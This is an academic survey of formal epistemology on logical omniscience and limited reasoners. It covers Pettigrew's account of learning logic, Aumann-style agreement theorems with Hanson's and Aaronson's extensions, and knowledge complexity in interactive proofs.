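The British statistician I. J. Good offered two other ways to accommodate logical learning. One was to let probabilities evolve as people think. Someone who learns that H entails E would set P(E given H) to 1 and then adjust their other credences until they are coherent again. Garber found that this doesn't work in Einstein's case, because if E is already certain, P(E given H) is 1 before anyone proves the entailment, and there is nothing to adjust. In other cases, there are many ways to restore coherence, some of which raise P(H) and some of which lower it.

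Good's other device was an assistant he called the Statistician's Stooge. Suppose we drop a needle at random onto a floor whose boards are as wide as the needle is long. The chance that it lands across a gap between boards is 2/π, or about 0.637, so we can estimate 2/π by dropping the needle many times. A coherent statistician can't learn anything this way, because they are already certain of every digit of 2/π. So the stooge drops the needle in another room and reports only that an event with some fixed chance happened 637 times in 1,000 independent trials.

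The statistician can now treat the chance, a mathematical constant, like any other unknown quantity and estimate it from data. If they start by considering every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, their estimate after the report is 638/1002, or about 0.637, and they will be about 95% sure that the true value is within 0.03 of it. Two stooges working independently could pool their counts in the usual way.

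This works only because the stooge hides something. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane examined the device in 2012, and in 2019 Seidenfeld and colleagues linked it to a failure of total evidence, the principle that people should use everything they know. If the stooge reveals that the chance is 2/π, a coherent statistician has to discard the estimate and adopt the exact value, which they supposedly knew all along. But someone who wanted to know 2/π couldn't use the answer without being told what the experiment was measuring. Seidenfeld and colleagues prefer to admit that people who are unsure about mathematics are incoherent, and to measure how incoherent they are by comparing the amount they can be made to lose for certain with the amount at stake.

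### Two ways of learning logic

Pettigrew allows the statistician to be unsure of the value of 2/π from the start, so he doesn't need to hide anything from them. He holds that credences should respond in the same way to observation and reasoning, because both remove worlds that were personally possible. He distinguishes two ways learning can remove worlds.

A person may already have a credence in a statement when they learn that it is true. For example, a student who gave credence 0.7 to a formula may hear from a tutor that it is a logical truth. Garber's scientist is in the same position with respect to "H entails E". Pettigrew says that such people should condition, and the standard arguments for conditioning carry over once we replace logically possible worlds with personally possible ones. David Lewis showed that anyone who plans to update differently will accept bets now and later that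 together lose money. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace showed that someone planning how to respond to new evidence should expect conditioning to give the most accurate results. Pettigrew and Ray Briggs showed that if a plan departs from conditioning, some other pair of present and future credences has better total accuracy in every open world.

Staffel and De Bona (2023), in *An Improved Argument for Superconditionalization*, give an example of how the betting argument works. An agent has credence 0.8 in E and 0.4 in "X and E". If she becomes certain of E, conditioning would put her credence in X at 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, but she plans to put it at 0.4. A bookmaker can exploit this in three steps:

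- She pays 40 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if X and E are both true.
- She pays 8 cents for a bet that returns 40 cents if E is false.
- Once she is certain of E, the bookmaker pays her 40 cents for a bet on which she owes a dollar if X is true.

Each price is fair given her credences at the time. If E is true, the first and third bets cancel out and the second returns nothing, so she has spent 48 cents and received 40, a loss of 8 cents.

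But a reasoner can become certain of something false. Staffel and De Bona point out that if E and X are both false, the agent in the example makes 32 cents. So these bets show only that failing to condition looks bad to someone who is sure of E. Pettigrew's argument covers only worlds the agent still regards as open after learning, so it has the same weakness. Staffel and De Bona repair it with an argument that covers every world that was open beforehand, including those the agent later excludes by mistake. They worry that their argument is too broad, because it also applies to someone who becomes certain of an obvious contradiction. They leave readers to decide whether a theory with update rules for such a person is still a theory of rationality.

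Mistaken certainty is a serious problem for sharing proofs. Andrew Wiles's first public proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained an error, so anyone who had ruled out every world in which that proof was flawed had ruled out the actual world. Conditioning can't restore that world's credence, because it only rescales the credences of the remaining worlds and leaves a credence of zero at zero. A cautious listener would instead condition on the fact that Wiles had announced a proof, which requires a credence about how often such announcements are wrong.

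In Pettigrew's second kind of learning, a person rules out worlds without learning any statement in which they had a credence. This happens when someone with credences only in A, B and C realizes that C means "A or B". Giving them a credence in the sentence "C means A or B" wouldn't help, because they would then have to learn what that sentence means, which raises the same problem.

Neither kind of learning can replace the other. Einstein was already certain of E, so he gave zero credence to the world in which H is true and E is false. Removing that world would therefore not change his credences. His discovery that H entails E can change them only if he has a separate credence in the entailment. But people also have to learn what "H entails E" means, which is different from finding out that a statement they already understand is true.

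Pettigrew recommends a rule called superconditioning for direct removal. The agent finds weights for the open worlds that reproduce her current credences, deletes the worlds she has ruled out, and scales up the rest. In his example, she knows that C means "A or B" and has credence 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in C. The weights must then be 2/12 for the world where A and B are both true, 1/12 for A alone, 6/12 for B alone and 3/12 for neither. Suppose she completes a truth table and finds that A and B can't both be true. She deletes the world where both are true and multiplies the other weights by 12/10, so her credences fall to 1/10 in A, 3/5 in B and 7/10 in C. Lewis's argument and the one by Briggs and Pettigrew apply here. The arguments based on expected accuracy don't, because they assume a credence in every world.

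The credences determine the weights in that example, but often they don't. Suppose two people each have credence 0.5 in A, in B and in C, and neither has noticed that C means "A or B". The first gives equal weight to all eight combinations of truth values. The second gives half the weight to all three being true and half to all three being false. Then both learn what C means. This leaves the first with four equally weighted combinations, and C is true in three of them, so her credence in C rises to 0.75. The second had given no weight to the combinations that were ruled out, so his credence stays at 0.5. They now disagree about C, although they started with the same credences, learned the same thing and followed the same rule.

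Otherwise, results of reasoning behave much like observations in Pettigrew's theory, as long as people keep to one list of worlds and one set of weights. Someone who learns two theorems is left with the same worlds in either order. A planned update can't raise a credence on average. Hearing the same theorem twice has no added effect, because the first announcement already removed the worlds in which the theorem is false. But a listener can't safely condition on every theorem someone shows them, because the rule can fail badly when the speaker chooses which proofs to present.

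### When it is worth thinking further

Pettigrew argues that people can have a reason to do logic even if ignorance of it is permissible. He uses a theorem that Good published in 1967, which Hacking had already used for the same purpose. Suppose you face a choice on Wednesday and can get some free information on Tuesday. On Monday, you should expect to do at least as well with the information as without it, and better if it might lead you to choose a better option. This is because, whatever you learn, the option you then choose will be at least as good, in light of what you learned, as the one you would have chosen in ignorance. That remains true when you average over everything you might learn.

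Logical information is worth getting if the expected gain is greater than the cost. Suppose Savage's bettor can win ten dollars by correctly saying whether a digit is odd or even. With credence 0.5 in each, the bettor expects to win five dollars by guessing and ten by computing the digit first, so it is worth paying up to five dollars for the computation. If a fairly reliable friend has said that the digit is even, raising the bettor's credence in this to 0.9, the computation is worth only one dollar.

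Pettigrew remarks that Savage seems to have known Good's theorem by 1954. The older theory lacked a credence in the digit strictly between 0 and 1, and without one the theorem gives the computation no value.

The same test explains why we judge some failures of logic more harshly than others. Pettigrew has taught logic for years and would be irrational to doubt De Morgan's laws, which relate "and", "or" and "not", because he could check them with almost no effort. A first-year student who doubts them may be rational. The effort needed to spot a contradiction varies gradually and from person to person, so we don't have to decide which contradictions are too obvious for a rational person to believe. The test also explains why we might expect an ideal agent to know all of logic but not every fact about the world. An agent with unlimited computing power could work out any theorem without effort,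 and so ought to, but observing the world would still take effort.

Some logical truths have no bearing on any decision. For these, Pettigrew uses a version of the theorem in which the gain is greater expected accuracy. To judge whether this gain justifies the time and effort of thinking, we have to say how much a given improvement in accuracy is worth to us, and people may reasonably give different answers. An agent's credences may also be compatible with several sets of weights, which give different values for the same piece of reasoning. Pettigrew holds that the agent definitely ought to do the reasoning only if it is worth the time and effort under every set of weights.

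Pettigrew's comparison doesn't include the cost of working out whether a calculation is worth doing, which is also a calculation. A bettor who spent six dollars' worth of effort on finding that a computation was worth five would have done better to guess. Working out in advance whether to make the comparison would have a cost too. In practice, people stop this regress with habits and rough guesses, which are often good enough. Still, Pettigrew has answered Savage only in part, because he has shown how thinking can have a value and a cost, but not how someone can take every cost of thinking into account before deciding whether to think.

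### Does the theory forbid anything?

Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, argues that theories of this kind are empty. His target is Robbie Williams's proposal, a close relative of Hacking's, in which the relevant worlds are those that might be actual as far as the person is concerned. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of rain tomorrow, a 50% chance of snow, and a 75% chance of one or the other. If it can't both rain and snow, the last figure should be 100%. But we can always suppose that this person hasn't ruled out a day with both, which makes the credences coherent. Dogramaci thinks it will always be more reasonable to attribute an extra possibility to someone than to accuse them of irrationality. A student who fully understands a proof and accepts all its premises could then doubt the conclusion without breaking any rule.

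Pettigrew replies that Dogramaci has confused two claims. For any statement, there could be someone who hasn't ruled out its being false, so there is no statement that everybody has to be certain of. But it doesn't follow that nobody has to be certain of anything. Pettigrew has proved many times that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p", so he has ruled out every world in which this fails and must be certain of it. If a mental glitch left him with a credence of 0.5, he would be breaking the rule.

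This shows that someone could violate the theory, but not how we could tell. If Pettigrew reported a credence of 0.5, we might say that a glitch had occurred, or that he had started to doubt his proofs and no longer ruled out the worlds he had excluded. To choose between these explanations, we need a way to find out which worlds a person has ruled out that doesn't rely on their credences, and Pettigrew deliberately leaves open how people rule worlds out.

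In comments on Dogramaci's paper, Williams suggested that the logic a person accepts might limit which worlds are open to them. But then anyone who accepts classical logic and the axioms of arithmetic would have to be confident of Fermat's Last Theorem, even without a proof. This brings back much of the problem that impossible worlds were supposed to solve.

Dogramaci prefers to tie the rules to knowledge. He holds that you have to be certain of something if you are in a position to know it and are, or ought to be, thinking about it. He borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen about a hiker who believes that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger and that she is near one, but doesn't conclude that she is in danger. She is irrational because the conclusion follows in one easy step and she ought to care about it. She has no duty to work out remote theorems in which she has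 no interest. Pettigrew's test gives a similar result, because the hiker's inference would take almost no effort and might save her life.

Skipper and Bjerring make a related complaint, that Hacking's theory describes people with no logical ability at all. Hacking refused to require that people accept even the simplest consequences of what they know, because such requirements threaten to build up step by step into logical omniscience. But ordinary people do draw simple consequences from what they know. Suppose you want to ask your boss for a raise, and you know she is in a generous mood only if she has cycled to work. You see no bicycle in the rack, so you decide to wait for another day. Skipper and Bjerring think a theory of limited reasoners should describe what such people can and can't infer with the resources they have.

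Pettigrew accepts that his theory doesn't do this and sees their project as complementary to his. They can describe how someone arrives at a logical truth, and he can say what credences the person should have afterwards and whether the effort was worthwhile. This division of labor seems fair, but it makes his test depend on their work. Whether the student should check De Morgan's laws depends on how much effort that would take, and we need a theory of what people can infer to know this.

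### Having the information without putting it together

In *Logical omniscience* (2026), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz questioned whether adding worlds describes the problem correctly. In his example, he makes a chess move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two moves. Someone could explain afterwards that the opponent can move a bishop to a certain square, leaving him only two replies, both of which allow checkmate. This would tell him nothing new, since he knew how every piece could move. Schwarz asks what impossible situation he was supposed to have had in mind when he thought the move was safe. It might be one in which the bishop couldn't reach the square, or one in which he had a third reply, but no answer seems right. He had all the information he needed but hadn't put it together, so he describes his problem as one of access rather than ignorance.

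Schwarz similarly describes explaining to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 whenever the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b is 10a + b, which is 9a + (a + b). Since 9a is divisible by 3, the number and a + b leave the same remainder when divided by 3. Schwarz says his daughter could not have objected at any point that he was telling her something she hadn't known.

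Pettigrew's modest conception of a world offers a partial answer. The chess player's open world can be just a row in a table that marks both "the bishop can reach that square" and "this move is safe" as true. Nobody has to be able to picture it in detail or explain how both statements could hold. The player's mistake was not deleting that row. This may be all we need to describe his bets before and after the explanation, but the table doesn't show why the explanation worked. He already accepted every statement in the explanation, yet hearing them again in the right order was enough to make him delete the row.

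Schwarz is also dissatisfied with the idea that people keep their information in separate fragments, the solution Elga and Rayo favor for cases like Watson and the bomb. A typical chess player can combine two or three relevant facts and act on the result, but not seven or eight. Schwarz says the fragmentation models he knows of don't account for this. He thinks the real question is how people retrieve information from memory in the form they need, which can go wrong in many ways. For example, the information may be poorly indexed or hard to convert from one form to another.

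He isn't sure a general theory of this is possible. What people can retrieve may depend on details of how their minds work and follow no simple pattern at the level of credences. That would limit what a speaker could predict about a listener. Two chess players might know the same rules, see the same board and think the same move safe, but a remark about the bishop might be enough to show one of them the checkmate while the other needed to hear every step.

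## Agreement and disagreement among limited reasoners, 1976 to 2025

People who have the same information can still disagree because they have reasoned about it differently. The standard theory of disagreement does not allow for this. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved its central result in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). If two people have a common prior, update it by conditioning, and have common knowledge of their credences in some event, then those credences are equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the credences, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that they know them, and so on.

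### Announcing credences in turn

We can turn one of Aumann's examples into a story. A letter is equally likely to be in any of four drawers, and drawers 1 and 4 are red. Alice and Bob want to know how likely it is that the letter is in a red drawer. Alice has found out whether it is in the top pair (drawers 1 and 2) or the bottom pair (3 and 4). Bob has looked in drawer 4. Each knows what the other has checked, but not what the other found.

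The letter is in drawer 1. Alice knows that it is in 1 or 2, so her credence that it is in a red drawer is 1/2. Bob knows only that it isn't in 4, so his credence is 1/3. They announce their credences in turn.

| Announcement | What the listener can work out |
|---|---|
| Alice: 1/2 | nothing, because she would have said this wherever the letter was |
| Bob: 1/3 | the letter isn't in drawer 4, or he would have said 1 |
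| Alice: 1/2 | it isn't in drawer 3 either: if she had known it was in the bottom pair, Bob's answer would have left only drawer 3, and she would have said 0 |
| Bob: 1/2 | they now agree |

Alice gives the same number twice, but Bob learns something from it the second time because she has now heard his answer.

Alice and Bob could each have predicted the other's opening credence, so people can know each other's credences and still differ. But their credences weren't common knowledge. As far as Bob knew, the letter might have been in drawer 3, and in that case Alice wouldn't have known whether he would say 1/3 or 1.

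The proof of the theorem starts with the set of possibilities that Alice and Bob's common knowledge leaves open. If we divide this set according to what Alice might have observed, her credence is the same in every part, so it is also the probability of the event over the whole set. Dividing the set according to what Bob might have observed shows the same for his credence. Since they have the same prior, the event has only one probability over the whole set, so the two credences are equal.

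A credence alone may not show how much evidence it is based on. In another of Aumann's examples, two people start by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, and each privately watches one toss. The one who sees heads has credence 2/3 that the next toss will be heads, and the one who sees tails has credence 1/3. Once they exchange these numbers, both move to 1/2. But someone who had seen three heads in four tosses would also have said 2/3. A listener who doesn't know how many tosses the other person saw can't tell how much to change their own credence, and the two may have to exchange revised credences several times. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that if the number of possibilities is finite, people who keep exchanging revised credences will agree after a finite number of announcements.

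People can agree without pooling everything they know. Suppose Alice sees one fair coin toss and Bob sees another, and each is asked for the probability that the coins match. Both say 1/2, so they agree immediately, even though combining what they saw would give them the answer.

In all these examples, people disagree only because they have observed different things, which is the only source of disagreement Aumann's theorem allows. If Alice and Bob had looked in the same drawers, they would have agreed before speaking. On a mathematical question they would agree whatever they had observed, because each would already be certain of the answer. But Aumann noted that some people respect each other's opinions and still disagree, and suggested that they may "ascribe to each other errors in calculating posteriors". He was thinking of systematic biases rather than slips in arithmetic.

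In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson point out that we can drop the assumption of logical omniscience by adding impossible worlds to the list of possibilities, as Hintikka and Garber did. The theorem then applies to mathematical questions too. But it requires Alice and Bob to give the same prior weight to every impossible world, and it is hard to see why they would, even if they have the same credence in every sentence they have considered.

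### Disagreement over shared data

The economists in Aragones and colleagues' *Fact-Free Learning* could disagree in a way that Aumann's theorem rules out. They have seen the same data, a table of growth rates, and we can suppose that they also have the same prior. But if each has noticed a different small set of variables that accounts well for growth, they may make different forecasts for the same country.

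Trying every set of variables would take 22 years of computing, which is impractical, so researchers search only some of them. One might start with trade and add whatever improves the fit most, while another starts with education and ends up with a different set. But checking a set that someone else has found is quick.

When the two economists meet, each can run the other's regression, and both can adopt whichever set of variables fits better. This settles a disagreement without new data on the economies. They may still disagree about how much extra fit justifies using an extra variable, which a regression can't settle.

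This plausibly explains why people with the same data disagree and why talking helps them, but the explanation depends on the result being easy to check. People often disagree about estimates that come from long calculations or from judgment, and a listener cannot check those estimates quickly.

### People who know that they make mistakes

Hanson had studied this harder case in his doctoral thesis, *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, and published the result as *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003). A Bayesian wannabe is someone who would like to condition perfectly on everything they know but can't do all the calculations. Hanson asked whether two such people with a common prior could go on openly disagreeing because of a mixture of different observations and different mistakes.

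Suppose Alice and Bob are estimating how many jelly beans are in a jar. Each has taken their own photographs and uses a different method of calculation. After a long discussion, Alice still says 900 and Bob still says 700, and both know that neither will change their estimate.

Hanson first splits each estimate into the ideal estimate that a perfect Bayesian would make from the same photographs and an error. He puts almost no restrictions on the errors, which can come from any method of calculation and can vary from one situation to another.

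He then asks only that people make some easy corrections for their errors. If Alice thinks that her estimates of this kind run 50 too high on average, she can subtract 50. Hanson proves that the correction with the smallest expected squared error is the one that brings her average error to zero. So once Alice and Bob have each made whatever corrections they can, each should estimate their own average error to be zero, because otherwise they would have a reason to correct their estimates again.

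Suppose for simplicity that in every situation where Alice and Bob would openly disagree in this way, she says 900 and he says 700. By the reasoning in Aumann's proof, their ideal estimates must have the same average over these situations. If that average is 850, Alice's errors average +50 and Bob's average −150. If it is 720, hers average +180 and his average −20. Whatever the ideal average is, her average error is 200 higher than his.

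Alice can do this subtraction. She estimates her own average error at zero, so she must estimate Bob's at −200. Bob estimates his own at zero. They therefore disagree about Bob's average error by 200, as much as they disagree about the beans.

Bob's average error is a single number, taken over all the situations in which they would disagree like this. It is the same in every one of those situations, so neither of them can have a photograph that gives evidence about it. Someone with enough computing power could work it out without looking at the jar. Hanson concludes that these people can knowingly disagree about a quantity only if they also disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error that doesn't depend on the state of the world. He also proves versions of this result for people who are only nearly sure that they disagree, or who do the bookkeeping only roughly.

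He illustrates a purely computational disagreement with two people valuing a gold coin. They agree on its radius, its thickness and the price of gold, but use different approximations to pi. If the coin is worth 500 × pi dollars, the person who uses 3.14 values it at $1,570, and the person who uses 22/7 values it at about $1,571.43. Each knows which approximation the other uses, and neither is willing to calculate further.

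In a 1997 message, *Re: Opinions as Evidence*, Hanson called a draft of the paper "Disagreements are about Computation, Not Information". He used "information" to mean what people learn by observing the world. If results of reasoning also count as information, his theorem implies that a lasting disagreement between people with a common prior always involves some logical information that at least one of them lacks.

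Alice and Bob therefore can't explain their disagreement by the fact that they happened to see different photographs. Each has to believe that the other calculates badly on average in situations like this one. Many people seem willing to believe such things. In a survey cited by Cowen and Hanson, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Cowen and Hanson tentatively conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest, because people favor their own reasoning in a way they would criticize in anyone else.

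Bob may be accurate on average over all the jars he has ever estimated and still be low on average in the cases where he and Alice end up 200 apart, so his good record doesn't refute her. Nor does her own good record show that she is unbiased in those cases, although she has to think she is if she is to stand by her estimate. That belief is the most questionable of Hanson's conditions. A modest person who disagreed this much with an equally good estimator might suspect that she was the one who was off. She would then correct her estimate, and the disagreement would shrink.

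The theorem does little to help Alice and Bob find out who is right. To calculate Bob's average error, they would have to work out what he and a perfect Bayesian would each say in an enormous number of possible situations. If they could do that, they could have estimated the beans perfectly in the first place. The theorem helps even less with purely mathematical questions. Two people who disagree about a digit of pi already disagree about something that no observation could settle, and learning that they also disagree about each other's reliability doesn't help them much. Hanson left open whether other easy conditions would narrow such disagreements further, and how we should expect the disagreements to develop over time.

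### How far to move

Hanson's essay *A Model Disagreement* gives a numerical answer for a simple case. Two people take turns estimating a total made up of many parts. On each turn, the speaker learns the size of one more part and announces a new estimate. A perfect reasoner would give no weight to her own previous estimate, because the other person has already taken it into account. She would only add her new part to the estimate he just announced.

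Hanson then adds a random error to each estimate to represent mistakes in thinking. The speakers remember only each speaker's last estimate, and they know how large the errors tend to be. These are some of the weights they should use after ten announcements, with new information and thinking errors both measured as variances.

| New information per turn | Thinking error per turn | Weight on own last estimate | Weight on the other's last estimate |
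|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When people make reasoning errors, a speaker's own last estimate becomes useful again because it doesn't contain the other person's latest error. She averages the two estimates, much as she would average two noisy measurements of the same thing. In the last row, the weights add up to only 0.5. With errors that large, she should stay close to what she would have guessed before the conversation.

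Cowen and Hanson use the same idea to argue that we should listen to people who think differently from us, even if they have no extra evidence. Someone who doesn't know which style of analysis is most reliable does better by averaging over several than by relying on the one they happen to have.

In this model, results of reasoning can be pooled almost like data, but only because Hanson assumes that the errors are independent and that everyone knows their size. If Alice and Bob had both used the same faulty formula, averaging their answers wouldn't remove the resulting error. The size of someone's errors is also much harder to know for a new kind of problem than for one they have often solved.

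### How long a conversation takes

Aumann's theorem describes people who already have common knowledge of each other's credences. In 2004 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, asked how long people would have to talk to reach that point. He proved that the conversation need not be absurdly long, although he had expected that it would be and that this would explain how honest people can disagree.

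Aaronson requires only approximate agreement, meaning that the two credences are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. He proves that two people with a common prior who announce their credences in turn reach it after at most 1/(δε²) messages. For example, they need at most 64 messages to agree within 1/4 with probability 3/4. Instead of announcing an exact number, each speaker can use two bits to say whether their credence is well above, well below or close to what an onlooker who had heard only the conversation would estimate. The total for a fixed δ is still of order 1/ε² bits.

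The bound doesn't depend on how much the two people know, so 64 messages would be enough even if each had read a different library.

Learning spreads credences out. Suppose Alice has credence 0.5 and is about to hear something that will move her to 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability. Her average credence stays at 0.5, but the average of its square rises from 0.25 to 0.3125. Aaronson shows that as long as two people's credences have more than a δ chance of being more than ε apart, each message raises this average square by more than δε². Since the square of a credence can't exceed 1, there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

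Real conversations don't go like this. In Aaronson's example, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will build a useful quantum computer by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks the chance is 90%. If they are Bayesians with a common prior, she should expect his next answer to be 90% on average. It might be 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but she can't predict that it will be lower than hers. Most people in her place would confidently predict a much lower answer, and they would usually be right. Cowen and Hanson report that people in laboratory experiments can also predict which way others will differ from them.

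Even a short conversation may require a great deal of thought. To interpret Bob's number, Alice has to consider everything he might have seen, what he would have said in each case, and how his answer would have depended on what he thought she had seen. Aaronson therefore designed a procedure for people with limited computing power. Alice imagines a sample of situations Bob might be in, then for each of these a sample of situations he might think she is in, and so on, with one layer for each message. Both people also add a little random noise to the numbers they announce, because a tiny mistake in calculating a credence could otherwise change which message someone sends. With this noise, even an observer with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the conversation from one between perfect Bayesians.

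The amount of work again doesn't depend on how much the two people know, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶). Even for very weak agreement, with ε and δ both 1/2, Aaronson's bound allows for more than 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ steps, a number with over 11,000 digits. He calls the procedure impractical and expects others can improve it. His main point is that complexity isn't a fundamental barrier to agreement, because the work doesn't grow with the amount of knowledge.

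That conclusion is too strong for disagreements about logic. Aaronson assumes that both people can work out, at least approximately, the quantity they are discussing for any fully described state of the world. If the question is whether a remote digit of pi is even, this assumption means they can already work out the answer. His procedure addresses the difficulty of reasoning about another person's evidence, but not the difficulty of reasoning about the subject itself. Aaronson also points out that Hanson's theorem doesn't fill this gap, because it provides no procedure for bringing Bayesian wannabes to agreement, even if they already agree about everything that doesn't depend on the state of the world.

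Aaronson also shows that the members of a larger network can agree after a number of messages that grows in proportion to the size of the group and to the square of the greatest distance between members. But Jan Hązła, Ali Jadbabaie, Elchanan Mossel and Amin Rahimian proved in 2019 that the calculations behind the messages can be extremely hard in networks where each person receives a private clue and then repeatedly tells their neighbors which answer they think most likely. Working out what a perfect Bayesian would say next is PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. It is just as hard to tell whether this Bayesian should be almost certain of one answer or of another.

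This is consistent with Aaronson's result. His agents have to imitate Bayesians only on average over their prior, so they can go wrong in unlikely conversations, while the hardness proof concerns the worst cases. Still, a person in such a network who hears the same answer from three neighbors may have no feasible way to work out how much their answers rest on the same clue.

### Sharing a prior without knowing it

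Aaronson thought that complexity couldn't explain why people disagree, so he attributed their disagreement to the lack of a common prior. He argued that Sunday school helps to give children their priors; they don't start with a prior over all religions and condition it on what their teacher says.

In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman (2015) objects that Aumann's proof needs more than a common prior. It must also be common knowledge between the two people which prior they share, that both update by conditioning and only on truths, and that anyone who knows something knows that they know it. Lederman shows that people can openly disagree if we weaken any of these assumptions. In his examples, the two people share a prior, condition on true evidence and know what they know, but not all of this is common knowledge between them.

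This can happen with Aumann's coin. Suppose Alice has seen heads and Bob has seen tails, and both started by treating every bias as equally likely. But Bob thinks there is a 50% chance that Alice started out favoring heads, so strongly that she would say 2/3 after seeing tails and more than 2/3 after seeing heads. When she says 2/3, he reasons that she either has his prior and saw heads, or favors heads and saw tails. Her answer was equally likely whichever way her toss landed, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and he stays at 1/3. If she has a matching doubt about his prior, she stays at 2/3. They can repeat these numbers forever, even though they started with the same prior.

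Doubts about someone's reasoning have the same effect. Suppose Bob knows that Alice shares his prior but thinks there is a 50% chance that she mixed up heads and tails in her calculation. Her answer of 2/3 is again equally likely either way, so he learns nothing from it, even if she calculated perfectly. This is a serious problem for limited reasoners, who make mistakes and know that others do too. Most doubts are milder. If Bob put the chance of a mix-up at 10%, the likelihood ratio would be 9, and he would move most of the way towards 1/2.

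Lederman concludes, contrary to Aaronson, that reasonable disagreement doesn't show that people lack a common prior. He gives the example of scientists with similar training, who may have the same prior and still disagree after decades of discussion without anyone being irrational.

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) studies how people and AI systems could come to agree about their tasks. Nayebi drops the assumption that agents start with a common prior, which the paper considers unlikely even between two people. For two agents with unlimited computing power and a single question, on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages are enough to reach agreement, where D is the number of possible states of the world. The proof relies on the agents being able to arrive at a common prior as they talk.

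If the question depends on 30 yes-or-no facts, there are about a billion possible states. With ε and δ both equal to 1/4, the second term in Nayebi's bound is only 256, so almost all of the bound's roughly one billion messages come from the number of states. People who share a prior and meet Aumann's other conditions need at most 64 messages, however many facts are involved.

Nayebi's bound for two agents is an upper limit, so they may need fewer than a billion messages. But Nayebi also proves a lower bound, and concludes from it that no procedure can avoid the work of reaching agreement across exponentially many tasks or agents. Agents with limited computing power who exchange noisy messages can still agree with high probability, but the work required then grows exponentially with the number of states, as well as with the number of agents and tasks.

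## Measuring information for observers with limited computing power, 1985 to 2026

The number of messages two people need to reach agreement doesn't measure how much either of them gains from a single message. Claude Shannon's theory of communication measures this gain, but only for a listener with unlimited computing power. Since 1985, computer scientists have developed measures for listeners with limited computing power.

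In Shannon's theory, the information that a message X carries about a source W is their mutual information, I(W; X), the average number of bits by which learning X reduces our uncertainty about W. Suppose a letter is equally likely to be in any of a cabinet's eight drawers, so our uncertainty is 3 bits. A message naming the half of the cabinet that holds the letter leaves four drawers, or 2 bits of uncertainty, so it carries 1 bit about the letter's location.

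Now suppose someone computes a second message, Y, from X alone, without looking in any drawers. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, Y can't carry more information about the letter than X did. To prove this, we can write the information in the two messages together in two ways:

I(W; X) + I(W; Y given X) = I(W; Y) + I(W; X given Y).

The second term on the left is zero, because anyone who has X could have worked out Y. The last term on the right can't be negative. So I(W; Y) is at most I(W; X).

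The inequality leads to some odd conclusions. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess without learning from human games. The rules of chess and the learning procedure both have short descriptions, and everything else came from computation, so by Shannon's standard AlphaZero learned almost nothing. The problem is that "could have worked out" puts no limit on how long the work takes.

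### A product and its factors

Suppose someone picks two random 1,024-bit primes and publishes their product. There are about 2¹⁰¹³ primes of that length, so our uncertainty about the pair starts at roughly 2,026 bits. The product removes all of it, because a number has only one set of prime factors. Announcing the factors afterwards therefore adds 0 bits, the amount of information Carnap and Bar-Hillel assigned to every valid deduction.

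But no published method would find the factors of such a number in a feasible time. A reader can easily work out a few facts about them. For example, if the product ends in 1, the factors must end in 1 and 1, in 9 and 9, or in 3 and 7. Such facts account for only a tiny part of the 2,026 bits.

We can see the same thing on a small scale with 8,051. Finding its factors by hand takes a few minutes of trial and error. Someone who is told that 83 is a factor can check this and find the other, 97, with a single division.

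### What the receiver couldn't have produced alone

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, included the receiver's limits in their definition of knowledge. Earlier formal work on knowledge assumed logical omniscience and dealt with private events, such as a coin toss that only some people saw. Goldwasser and colleagues instead studied objects that are open to everyone, and assumed that people have limited resources. They compared this to physics, in which nature is available to all.

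Their informal answer is that the messages that convey knowledge are "those that transmit the output of an unfeasible computation". If Alice sends Bob a thousand random bits, the message contains a thousand bits of Shannon information but conveys no knowledge, because Bob could have tossed coins himself. If she sends him the factors of a large public number, the message conveys knowledge even though it contains no Shannon information.

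It would be strange to say this of coin tosses that recorded something, such as the winners of a thousand matches, because Bob could produce a list that looked like the real one but not the right list. In the setting that Goldwasser and colleagues studied, however, Alice's messages depend only on a public input and random choices, so they carry no empirical information about anything else. What remains is close to logical information alone.

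They make the idea exact by asking how well Bob could fake the conversation. A simulator is a program that receives the same public input as Bob and writes imitation conversations in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A test, which must also run in polynomial time, gives a verdict on a real or imitation conversation. Bob has gained no knowledge if, for some simulator, every test is almost equally likely to give a particular verdict on either kind, with only a negligible difference in probability. More generally, the conversation conveyed at most k bits if some simulator keeps that difference to at most 1 − 1/2ᵏ, plus a negligible amount, for every test.

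Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the formula with a reporter deciding whether to phone a police officer about a crime. She needn't call if she could type out the same conversation at home. If what she types would be a faithful version of the conversation with probability 1/4, a test can separate the typed conversation from the real one by at most 3/4, which is 1 − 1/2². The officer can then give her at most two bits of knowledge, which may not be useful. The formula makes sense if we think of the simulator as guessing, since a random guess at a k-bit answer is right with probability 1/2ᵏ.

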